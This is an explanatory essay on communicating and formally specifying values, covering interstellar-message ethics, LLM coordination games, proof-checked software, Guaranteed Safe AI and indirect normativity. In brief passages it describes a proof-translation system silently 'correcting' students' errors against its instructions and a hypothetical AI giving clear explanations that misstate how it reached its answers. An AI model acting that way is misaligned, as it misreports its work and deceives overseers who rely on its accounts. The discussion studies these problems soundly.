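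However, these guarantees depend on the assistant seeing the true reward after every round, which in effect gives it perfect sensing. A real assistant would see a smile, a complaint or a rating, and would have to interpret that too. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also fix the sequence of preferences before the game starts, so the assistant cannot influence what the human wants. They prove that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

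Learning all of a person's values by interaction also faces a more general objection. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as reaching agreement about a set of tasks. Agreement is always possible, but the communication it takes can grow exponentially with the size and number of the tasks, even for ideally rational agents who start with the same prior. This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee that covers everything, but a weaker one against learning a few important values, or values as regular as the Minecraft buildings.

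### Partners without a convention

Two agents may have to cooperate before they have had any chance to learn from each other, a problem researchers call zero-shot coordination. The main obstacle is convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. Driving on the left is an example. Agents that train with copies of themselves tend to develop arbitrary conventions and then fail with strangers. A method called Other-Play discourages conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Off-belief learning begins by training agents to read a partner's past actions only for their literal content.

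*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner, Bob, can see the animal. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. If the players share a convention for what the light means, using it earns 10 points. Without one, a guess based on the light earns nothing on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points, so Alice should show Bob the animal instead of signalling which one it is.

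Several leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat despite noting that neither code was inherently preferable, while GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but reverses the animals in German (*Hund*, *Katze*). GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, although it had no consistent code to share with its copy.

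When Hayler and colleagues gave both players a written principle of avoiding arbitrary conventions, the models did much better and consistently removed the wall. But the principle was itself a prior agreement in a language both players understood, and in other games it made them too cautious to form useful conventions during play. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead used the surroundings, training agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects as their partners. These agents coordinated better with unfamiliar partners.

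Newer models have done far better in more complicated games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, and improve them by having them play with copies of themselves. They then paired programs from separate runs. On two kitchen layouts where partners must establish a convention during play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 6 and 23 for the best of four earlier methods. Partners in this game can watch each other and adjust, whereas Alice gets no sign of how Bob will read the light until he has guessed.

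Chirra and colleagues also ran tests with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. They paired Fable's programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Without a description of those conventions, the programs averaged 14.9 points. With one, they averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

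These partners had a good deal in common from the start, because the models that wrote their programs had learned from human text. Chirra and colleagues found some evidence that the models had not simply memorised solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts, yet its programs beat the earlier methods on all of them. But the researchers did not try to measure how much the models' shared background helped. The instructions also told every model how its game awarded points, so the partners did not have to agree on what was worth achieving, only on how to play.

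## Writing good, duty and altruism in formal notation

Unlike the instructions for those games, a one-way message cannot use a language the receiver already knows to state what is worth achieving. A sender who wants the receiver to protect whatever can suffer has to teach words like "good", "ought" and "benefit" within the message itself. Freudenthal attempted this in the third chapter of his book on Lincos. Later writers have tried to define altruism in logic, to illustrate it with games, and to prove a moral principle by computer.

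### Ben and Mal

Freudenthal could not show the receiver a kind act, so he staged conversations. Actors called Ha, Hb and Hc ask each other sums, and the questioner then responds with "Ben" or "Mal", from the Latin for "well" and "badly". The line "Ha Inq Hb ?x 4x = 10", for example, means that Ha asks Hb which x makes 4x equal to 10. Bassi and Latronico reproduce these cases:

| Question | Answer | True? | Response |
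|---|---|---|---|
| ?x 2x = 5 | 5/2 | yes | Ben |
| ?x 4x = 10 | 10/4 | yes | Mal |
| ?x 4x = 10 | 1/4 | no | Mal |
| ?x 4x = 10 | 5/2 | yes | Ben |
| ?x x = 100 + 1 | 100 + 1 | yes | Mal |
| ?x x = 100 + 1 | 101 | yes | Ben |

Ha rejects 10/4 because Hb has not reduced the fraction, and 100 + 1 because it only repeats the question. Since a true answer can be Mal, "Ben" and "Mal" cannot simply mean "true" and "false". They apply to acts rather than statements. Ha makes this distinction in the last conversation, stating in Lincos that Hb's answer is true but that the event of his giving it is Mal.

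According to Latronico, Freudenthal's speakers call four kinds of act Mal: saying something false, giving an uninformative answer, giving an unclear one, and speaking when nobody asked. A human can see that all four break the rules of helpful conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice later called conversational maxims. Latronico argues that a receiver who did not already know such rules would never find what the four acts have in common, because the sentences themselves don't show it. Freudenthal did require his receivers to have a language of their own, so they might well know some such rules. But the rules concern only speech, and understanding why an unreduced fraction is a bad answer would give a receiver little help in understanding that cruelty is bad.

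The lessons also never state that anything is good. Joseph Blum's *Book Review* of Lincos notes that the two words at first "simply indicate approval or disapproval". Freudenthal did this deliberately. Ollongren, in a chapter of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), quotes his refusal to "pronounce valuating judgements otherwise than by the mouth of an acting person".

### Other meanings that fit

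Even "approval" is only one of the meanings that fit the six cases. The sender would need further conversations to exclude the others:

| What "Ben" might mean | Why it fits | A conversation that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| "true and in its simplest form" | It matches every case | Hc answers a question meant for Hb, truly and simply, and Ha says Mal |
| "as I expected" | Questioners often know the answer | Ha predicts that Hb will say 10/4, Hb does, and Ha says Mal |
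| "permitted" | Ha accepts 5/2 and refuses 10/4 | Ha allows an answer in any form, Hb says 10/4, and Ha still says Mal |
| "that ends the exchange" | Hb tries again after Mal and stops after Ben | Ha says Ben to half an answer and asks for the rest |
| "you lose" | The actors might be playing a game of avoiding the right answer | Ha says Ben to a move that Hb was clearly trying to make |

Freudenthal's examples of unsolicited answers deal with the first alternative. The conversations about expecting and permitting need words the receiver has not yet learned, so it would have to keep several meanings in mind for a long time.

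None of these conversations would get the receiver from "Ha approves" to "it is good". The sender could show that approval can be mistaken by having Ha take back a verdict, but the receiver would still have to work out what standard Ha had failed to meet. Ollongren also describes an actor called Hg who stands for all good people, but this doesn't help much, since the receiver can learn who Hg is only from what Hg approves of.

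Freudenthal was confident. In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he wrote that he had often given conference audiences Lincos texts to decipher and had always succeeded, though he admitted that this was not a well-controlled experiment (Freudenthal, 1970). His audiences also already knew from school that teachers say "good" after a right answer. In the same letter, he wrote that Etruscan and Mayan texts are hard to decipher partly because they concern an old religion that modern readers do not know. Human morality might be just as unfamiliar to an alien.

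### Wishes, promises and games

Freudenthal moved on from approval to what the actors know and want. At first, "know" means having been told the answer. Then Hb knows about a noise that nobody told him about, and when Ha asks why, Hb uses a new word, Ani, intended to mean "perceive". Latronico notes that a strict logician could equally conclude that Ani means "has said something false", since Hb's claim contradicts the earlier lessons about knowing. The receiver has to assume that the sender is extending the meaning of "know" and not talking nonsense.

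Freudenthal describes the steps that follow:

- **Wishing:** an actor refuses to answer with "I don't want to", or announces an action with "I want to".
- **Promising and obligation:** two actors promise each other to do something, and a third states that they are therefore obliged to do it.
- **Politeness:** an actor may tell another outright what he wants done, but putting it as a question is more polite.

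The lesson on promising conveys the form of a duty rather well, because it shows what creates the obligation and lets a bystander draw the conclusion. But if the actors always keep their promises, "obliged to" could just mean "going to". The sender would need an actor who breaks a promise, and a bystander who says that he was obliged to keep it and that breaking it was Mal. This would also help with the sender's original line, ∀x (Sx → Px), which nothing marks as a request rather than a report. The conversation would show that an obligation still holds when the actor ignores it, whereas a report is wrong if events do not match it.

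The chapter ends with games, from which a receiver could discover a goal without relying on a word for it. In one game, Ha and Hb take turns adding a number from one to ten to a running total, and whoever passes 100 wins. A player who wants to pass 100 should leave the total at 2, 13, 24 and so on up to 90. From 90, the opponent can reach at most 100, and the player can then pass it. A player who wants to avoid passing 100 should instead leave the total at 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100. A receiver who worked out the best strategy could therefore tell from skilled play which outcome the players were after, and whether Freudenthal's word for "win" meant winning or losing. If Ha then said Ben to Hb's winning move, it would be hard to translate Ben as "you lose".

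The method works because the outcome of the game is a number in the message, where the receiver can see it, while an injury is not. The actors in this chapter have no bodies, and Freudenthal called them "vague shadows". The worst that happens to them is losing a game and paying a forfeit. In another game, two players can combine against a third, who tries to break up the alliance by offering one of them an advantage, but nothing in the lesson indicates why anyone would want the advantage.

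How Freudenthal introduces animals is also awkward for a sender who cares about suffering. A new actor, Ba, notices events and makes unintelligible sounds but cannot speak, count or calculate, and the others put Ba in the class "animal". The receiver learns what Ba cannot do, but not whether anyone could hurt Ba. The sender would want to group humans with many animals, but the first distinction in Lincos separates them.

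### Altruism as a formula

Ollongren tried definition instead of drama. Ollongren (2013), in *Human Altruism*, set out to characterise altruism in logical terms that senders could use in a message once people had agreed on them. His chapter in Vakoch's volume gives a version in the type-theoretic language he had developed for interstellar messages. Its central line is:

Action-moral-behavior : Actor → Goods → Actor → Benefit → Prop

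The function "Action-moral-behavior" takes an actor, some goods, a second actor and a benefit ("none", "moderate" or "large"), and produces a proposition. So "Action-moral-behavior Ha goods Hb large" means that Ha acts morally towards Hb, using the goods, with a large benefit to Hb. The notation treats this like any other claim, true or false. It has no sign for "ought", so even a reader who decoded it perfectly would not learn whether the sender recommends such acts.

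Ollongren then defines altruism as any of three things: Ha's act brings Hb a moderate benefit, or it brings Hb a large one, or it brings Ha none. He wants to exclude acting for one's own benefit, which he calls a kind of egoism. But the printed definitions use "moderate", "large" and "none" as variables, which any benefit can replace. With "large" in all three places, the definition makes Ha altruistic towards Hb if at least one of these is true:

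1. Ha acts morally towards Hb, with a large benefit.
2. Ha acts morally towards Hb, with a large benefit.
3. Ha acts morally towards Ha, with a large benefit.

According to the third line, someone who does himself a large favour is altruistic towards Hb, which Ollongren meant to rule out. The repair is to make the three sizes fixed values and to require both that Hb benefits and that Ha does not. Human readers can make this repair because they already know what altruism is, but a receiver learning the concept from the formula could not.

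The repaired definition still rests on Action-moral-behavior, which Ollongren does not define, and he says that Goods and Benefit are "left unspecified". A receiver could therefore take the goods to be poisons and the three sizes to be amounts of injury. Altruism would then mean injuring someone else while staying unharmed oneself, and nothing in the formulas would reveal the mistake. Ollongren concludes that there are "ample possibilities" for explaining human views on morality and altruism, but he also wants the message to include texts, music and simple drawings of altruism in action, so his claim does not rest on the logic alone.

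In the same volume, the researcher Yvan Dutil proposes fairness as a topic, on the grounds that every civilisation has to divide limited resources. This suits formal notation better, because rules for dividing things have a good deal of mathematical content. One of his conditions is that nobody should envy anyone else's share. For two people, a and b, this requires:

∑Uₐ(Sₐ) ≥ ∑Uₐ(S_b) and ∑U_b(S_b) ≥ ∑U_b(Sₐ)

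Sₐ is the share that a receives, and Uₐ measures how much each thing in a share is worth to a. One way to meet the condition is for a to divide the goods and b to choose. In Dutil's example with ten objects, a makes two piles, each worth 50 to a, and b takes the pile worth 65 to b and leaves the one worth 35.

Formal notation can distinguish two human ideas of fairness. Dutil takes a case from the Talmud in which one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. Dividing it in proportion to the claims gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The Talmud gives the first person the undisputed half and splits the other half equally, so they get 3/4 and 1/4. A receiver could learn both rules precisely and apply them to new cases. But U remains a list of numbers. The receiver would see that an object is worth 17 to one person and 2 to the other, but would not know whether it feeds them, amuses them or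 relieves their pain.

### Stars, health and Tit for Tat

One proposal does connect benefit and harm to something physical. *An algorithmic approach to communicating reciprocal altruism in interstellar messages* (Vakoch and Matessa, 2011) begins with an algorithm that describes how stars lose mass as they evolve, which alien astronomers should recognise. It then describes a similar process on a human scale, where keeping or losing mass represents keeping or losing health and ultimately life.

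Vakoch and Matessa can use this analogy to present a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that two players each lose 1 unit of mass if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. Tit for Tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, two Tit for Tat players lose 10 units each, and two constant defectors lose 30 each. Against a constant defector, a Tit for Tat player loses 32 and the defector loses 27. Vakoch and Matessa use such comparisons to explain reciprocal altruism, in which a short-term sacrifice for someone else also serves one's own long-term interest.

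This improves on Ollongren's unspecified benefits, because the receiver can measure mass and understands what it means for a star to lose it. But the analogy cannot show that the loss is bad. A star is no worse off for shedding gas, and a person who loses weight may be healthier for it. The receiver has to add that the human players would rather keep their mass, and that this matters.

Tit for Tat also gives the receiver no reason to cooperate unless it expects to meet the same player again. The sender of a one-way message will never return a favour or punish a betrayal. The receiver might therefore accept the whole argument and apply it only to its neighbours.

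An alien receiver might also wonder why anyone had sent it a lesson in altruism. In Vakoch's volume, Mark Langston considers the same question with humans as the receivers, though he offers no notation. He separates the act of signalling from the content of the signal, either of which can be altruistic or selfish. A friendly-looking beacon might be a lure, and a helpful-looking blueprint might be for a weapon. Langston rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a guide here. In that game, a sender would gain most by being selfish while the receiver assumed it was altruistic, but both sides must know how the other will interpret their actions and what effect those actions will have. Even among humans, a raised thumb means approval in America but, as he notes, gives offence in many Arab cultures.

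Langston concludes that receivers should prepare for the worst and hope for the best. His argument applies especially to messages about morality, since an altruist and a fraud could both transmit the same definition of altruism. The expense of a powerful transmitter would not show that the sender was sincere, because a sender trying to lure receivers would need one too.

### Ethical theories checked by machine

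Some philosophers and computer scientists have written whole ethical theories in a form that a computer can check. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a formal version of an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which can make statements about properties as well as about individual things. Gewirth had argued in the 1970s that anyone who acts for a purpose is committed to a moral principle. In outline:

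1. I act for a purpose, so I must regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
5. My claim rests only on my being an agent with purposes, so every such agent has the same right.

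In slightly simplified notation, the conclusion is:

∀x (PPA x → RightTo x FWB)

PPA stands for "prospective purposive agent" and FWB for "freedom and well-being". The computer checked that this follows from the premises. It also found an interpretation that makes all the premises true, so they do not contradict one another. This is useful because philosophers have disputed for decades whether Gewirth's argument is valid, and the formal version shows exactly which assumptions are enough to reach its conclusion.

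The computer did not check the assumptions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define an agent as someone who acts on some purpose, and a right in terms of obligation and interference. They take as given what it is to act on a purpose, to need something for a purpose, to be good for someone, to interfere, and to have freedom and well-being. They also get from value to duty by assuming, roughly, that whatever an agent must regard as good ought to be the case if it is possible. Many of Gewirth's critics object to the step from 3 to 4, and a proof that assumes a link between the two cannot answer that objection.

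The premises narrow down what FWB can mean. Every agent must need it for every purpose and be able to have it or lack it. A supply of energy meets both conditions, so a receiver could take the theorem to be about fuel. Even on the intended reading, the theorem gives no right to a creature that can suffer but does not act for purposes.

Lavanya Singh's 2022 formalisation of Kant's ethics in the same proof assistant divides the work between person and program in a similar way. An act passes Kant's test if someone could still achieve their goal by it if everyone acted that way. Singh's program can derive that a false promise fails the test, but only after a person has supplied the relevant facts, such as that nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones.

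These theories are better models for a sender than a bare definition of altruism. A receiver who decoded one would know which acts the norm covers, what it implies in a new case, and which premises someone would have to deny to reject the norm. The receiver would still need to find out what counts as interference or well-being.

Gewirth also argues that any agent who denies the principle contradicts itself, which would give the receiver a reason to care. But a receiver can reject the premise that links value to duty without contradicting itself. A receiver that accepts every premise has a proof of what it ought to do but can still act as before, just as deriving the conclusion in the proof assistant Isabelle didn't change anything else the software does.

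## Formal specifications of AI behaviour

If engineers can state exactly what a program must do, a machine can check a proof that the program does it. The proof is useful even if it motivates no one. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they wanted, so it would work just as well on a proof written by an alien.

### Proofs about programs and theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent example, a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many semi-random inputs to check for crashes, and turned them into formal claims about every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs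 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines for Rocq, the proof assistant that Ollongren used under its earlier name, Coq. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

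The method works because the property concerns the program itself. In the formal model of the computer, a crash is a definite kind of state, and Claude had to show that no run of the program reaches one. The proof's only assumption about the outside world is that the real chip and operating system behave like the ones in the model, so a faulty chip could still crash a program that Claude had proved safe. Nobody has to trust Claude, though. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can invent nonsense without doing damage, because the checker rejects every invalid proof.

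Crashes are unusually easy to specify as bugs, since hardly anyone wants software to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. If an online shop applies a discount twice but keeps running, a tool that looks for crashes finds nothing wrong. To prove that the shop has no such bug, someone must first write down the rule about discounts.

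In mathematics, the formal language can contain everything a claim is about. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that nobody can yet explain why the argument works. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts the development of one of the programs that accepted the proof, a checker that had itself been formally verified.

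### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A checked proof certifies the formal statement, which may not be what its author meant. The Riemann proof largely avoids this problem because Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis. Other statements have to be written from scratch, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily that can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless Lean version might read:

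∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this statement as well formed, but its ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover the mistake because they could not prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. *Xena* also describes a formal version of a famous theorem about finite groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

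A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In December the company posted six papers that set out to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a certain kind of space must be an ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one of the infinitely many counterexamples claimed in the papers.

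Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems made errors when translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these changed the original meaning. Newer models did much better. Among 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that an automatic judge had rejected, a closer review by Opus 5.5 itself and GPT-6.1 Sol found only four real errors. The judge may have missed a few other errors, but the problem is shrinking quickly for textbook mathematics. Errors may be more common in harder material. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found a change of meaning in 19 per cent of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis.

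*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2 per cent of the students' correct steps and 18 per cent of their incorrect ones. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the Lean version would not compile, so the system quietly corrected the mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If a similar system translated values into a formal language, it might also "correct" unusual ones.

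Mathematicians can catch such errors because they know what the theorem ought to say and share exact definitions of its terms, but software engineers have a harder job. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. Anyone specifying an AI's values would also lack shared definitions, since no reviewed library defines "harm".

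### Guarantees about the physical world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending proofs from programs to their effects. They called the approach Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. People can inspect it, unlike the representations inside a neural network.
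- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, or that it will do so with at least a certain probability.

Suppose a machine gives a patient a painkiller every hour. In the world model, half the drug in the blood disappears each hour, so if c is the current concentration and d is what the next dose adds, the new concentration is c/2 + d. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds 10. A machine that never lets d exceed 5 meets this specification, because if c is at most 10, then c/2 + 5 is also at most 10. If the patient starts below the limit, the proof covers every hour from then on, which testing could not do.

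Now suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and 80 per cent of the drug remains after each hour. With doses of 5, the concentration rises from 0 to 5, 9 and 12.2, and approaches 25. The patient gets an overdose even though the proof contains no mistake.

Defenders of the approach would answer that the world model should include this uncertainty. If the model allows anything from 50 to 80 per cent of the drug to remain, a limit of 2 on each dose is provably safe for every patient in that range, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. They also have a strong argument that a gatekeeper that blocks every action without a valid proof does not need the AI system to adopt anyone's values, or even to understand them. AI systems can now write the proofs, which used to take the most work.

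But the lower limit gives some patients less relief than they could safely have, and somebody has to know that 80 per cent is really the worst case. Andrew Dickson objected more broadly on LessWrong in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the world would need models and measurements of things like human bodies that we are unlikely to have soon. This objection seems right for a general-purpose system that can talk to millions of people, but it is weaker for a machine with few possible actions in a well-understood setting.

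The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) chose settings of that kind for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at its launch. ARIA planned for experts and AI systems to build the world models and specifications together, with possible uses in electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. The software proofs of 2026 suggest that the verifier is the most advanced of the three parts. In the 123-library project, the world model described a chip and an operating system, and the specification came from existing tests, but a hospital has no comparable description or tests.

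### The mother in the burning building

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies, by any available route. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. He cannot describe a rescue to the device in English, so he gives it a photograph to identify her and asks it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building.

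The obvious fix is to require that she be alive, but then she might survive in a coma. If she must also be unhurt, the device could save her in a way that kills a firefighter. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality, because the device may sacrifice anything the user leaves out.

A human rescuer would need to be told only "Get my mother out!", partly because the rescuer already cares about most of what the son left unsaid, and partly because a person with a ladder cannot blow up the building by accident. The second reason suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's conclusion. A specification has to exclude only the bad outcomes that the system could bring about, so it can be short for a weak or tightly confined system but has to cover more as the system can find more routes to its goal.

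### A definition of harm

One way to avoid listing every bad outcome is to define harm in general. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action. In simplified form, the expected harm of an action a is:

harm(a) = E[max(0, U(default) − U(a))]

U measures how good the outcome is for the person, and E is the average over everything that might be true of them. The max means that benefits to some people cannot cancel out harm to others.

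Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover untreated and the rest die. Drug A cures 60 per cent of those who would have died and does nothing to the others. Drug B kills 20 per cent of patients, whether or not they would have recovered, and cures everyone else. Both drugs leave 80 patients in every 100 alive, so survival rates don't distinguish them. But drug B kills ten patients in every 100 who would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the definition gives drug B an expected harm of 0.1 and drug A an expected harm of zero.

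The formula does badly when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a nurse poisons a patient a moment before a second nurse would have done the same. The patient would have died anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a different definition in the same year. It depends on whether the act actually caused the bad outcome, so it can attribute the harm to the first nurse.

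The default is harder to settle. A doctor who withholds a painkiller harms the patient if the default is "normal care", but not if it is "no treatment". The formula works with either default and any numbers for U, so a designer has to make these moral judgements before the calculation can start.

### What rewards and temporal logic can express

Many AI systems learn by trying to maximise their total reward, which comes from a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some simple tasks cannot be expressed this way. Suppose a cart passes two crossings and must keep left at both or right at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right at the first crossing, and L₂ and R₂ those at the second. The two acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs of routes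 add up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by letting the reward at the second crossing depend on what the cart did at the first.

Temporal logic can express the cart's rule directly. It adds G for "always" and F for "eventually" to ordinary logic, so the rule is (G left) ∨ (G right). A rule that every request must get an answer is G(request → F answer), but however long a system delays its answer, it has not yet broken this rule. The usual form of temporal logic also cannot state that a bank would have treated an applicant the same way if she had been a man, because its formulas each apply to a single course of events and this claim compares two.

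Researchers have developed richer logics for such comparisons, so expressive power is not the main obstacle. The sender could write G ∀x (Sx → Px), meaning that whatever can suffer is always protected. This formula is clearer about time, but the receiver could still interpret S as applying to Bob and the rock.

### Values as taxonomies

Most researchers who try to align AI systems with human values never define those values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most used preferences as a stand-in. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) instead represents a value explicitly, as a diagram that starts from a general label such as "fairness", branches into more specific ideas, and ends in properties that a computer can check. Each idea has an importance between −1 and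 1, where −1 means complete opposition.

The main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for much more help than they offer. A community that supported older people rejected this, because its older members mostly needed help and could not offer it. It took fairness to mean sharing the work equally among the volunteers. The diagram can represent both meanings, and a community can see which one its software applies.

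The checkable properties are still only approximations. Osman and d'Inverno consider counting how often a member offers help, or how often others accept the offer. A member could satisfy the first measure by offering help only when nobody needs it, or fail the second because nobody likes them. The importance scores lose information too. In the example, a general value's importance is the average of the scores of the ideas below it, so two ideas scored 1 and −1 average to 0, the same as two ideas that nobody cares about.

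These are reasons to keep revising the diagram, as Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to do. Their method depends on people who already have a sense of fairness and can tell when a property fails to match it. An alien receiver could run all the checks without having a sense of fairness.

### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no formal object, whether a reward function, a learned model of preferences or a set of written principles, can capture human values well enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. The argument combines three old philosophical problems.

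Spizzirri begins with David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what ought to be done. If someone chooses A over B, the choice might express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri claims that observing more behaviour could never settle which. That goes too far, since commitments usually outlast whims. Hume's point still holds, because even a complete account of what people want does not establish that a machine should provide it. But a designer can state that it should. Spizzirri replies that this is a moral assumption, which is true, but a specification is supposed to contain those. Children also learn morality from what they see and hear, even though those facts alone do not entail it.

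Spizzirri next draws on Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Suppose a town cannot decide between funding a library and funding a shelter, and adding £100 to the library's budget would not settle it. If each option had a score, the two scores would have to be equal, and the extra £100 would then make the library score higher. So no single scale fits the town's values. Formal languages can, however, express an incomplete ranking. Spizzirri answers that a system still has to choose one option when it acts, and that this brings back a hidden weighting. But choosing the library does not imply that the shelter was worse. A specification could rule out unacceptable options and allow either of these two.

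The third problem is that an AI system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, after an older puzzle about how a reasoner can tell what is relevant to an action. Suppose designers require "transparency", meaning clear explanations. A later system could meet that requirement while giving clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. This is his strongest point, but the example does not show that every specification must fail in this way. The no-crash property, for instance, will keep its meaning, and a more careful designer could have required accurate explanations, since people knew about insincere ones long before AI.

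Spizzirri thinks the three problems are worse together, because solving each one requires solving the others. For instance, learning values from data requires the data to converge, but people's values conflict. He rejects regular updating as a "moving trap", since every new version has the same defects. Yet a slightly outdated version may do little damage if people can still correct it. The danger is in errors that people don't notice or can't undo, and he does not answer the empirical question of how common those are.

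The best reply is that safety may not require a complete account of human values. A designer could set a few firm limits formally and leave the rest to continuing human judgement. Spizzirri claims to have found a ceiling on what specification can achieve, but he accepts that partial specifications, revised over time, may work in practice. His alternative, in which values develop through interaction, also needs someone to specify the training environment and what counts as success.

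## Mathematical definitions that point to human values

Mathematicians can define a number exactly without being able to work it out. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, gives the example of the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which has more than 10²⁹ digits and will never be written down. Some AI researchers hope to specify human values in the same way, by defining a process that identifies the values rather than listing them. The process might be a thoughtful person reflecting for a very long time, and its result would become the AI's goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity.

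Designers who define values through a process don't have to lock in their present opinions. *Normative extrapolated volition* imagines someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A list of his current wishes would include revenge, but a process that included the talk would leave it out. The definition also needs no symbol for "can suffer", because the process is supposed to work out what matters about suffering. However, each version of this approach depends on something that mathematics cannot supply.

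### One person thinking for centuries

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the first precise version, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). In outline, it works like this:

1. Record in detail how one person's brain responds to many different inputs.
2. Define the person mathematically as the simplest model that fits the recording.
3. Describe a virtual setting in which the modelled person can think for centuries, with an extremely powerful computer to help.
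4. Let U be the utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that the person finally settles on.
5. Give the AI system the goal of making U as high as possible.

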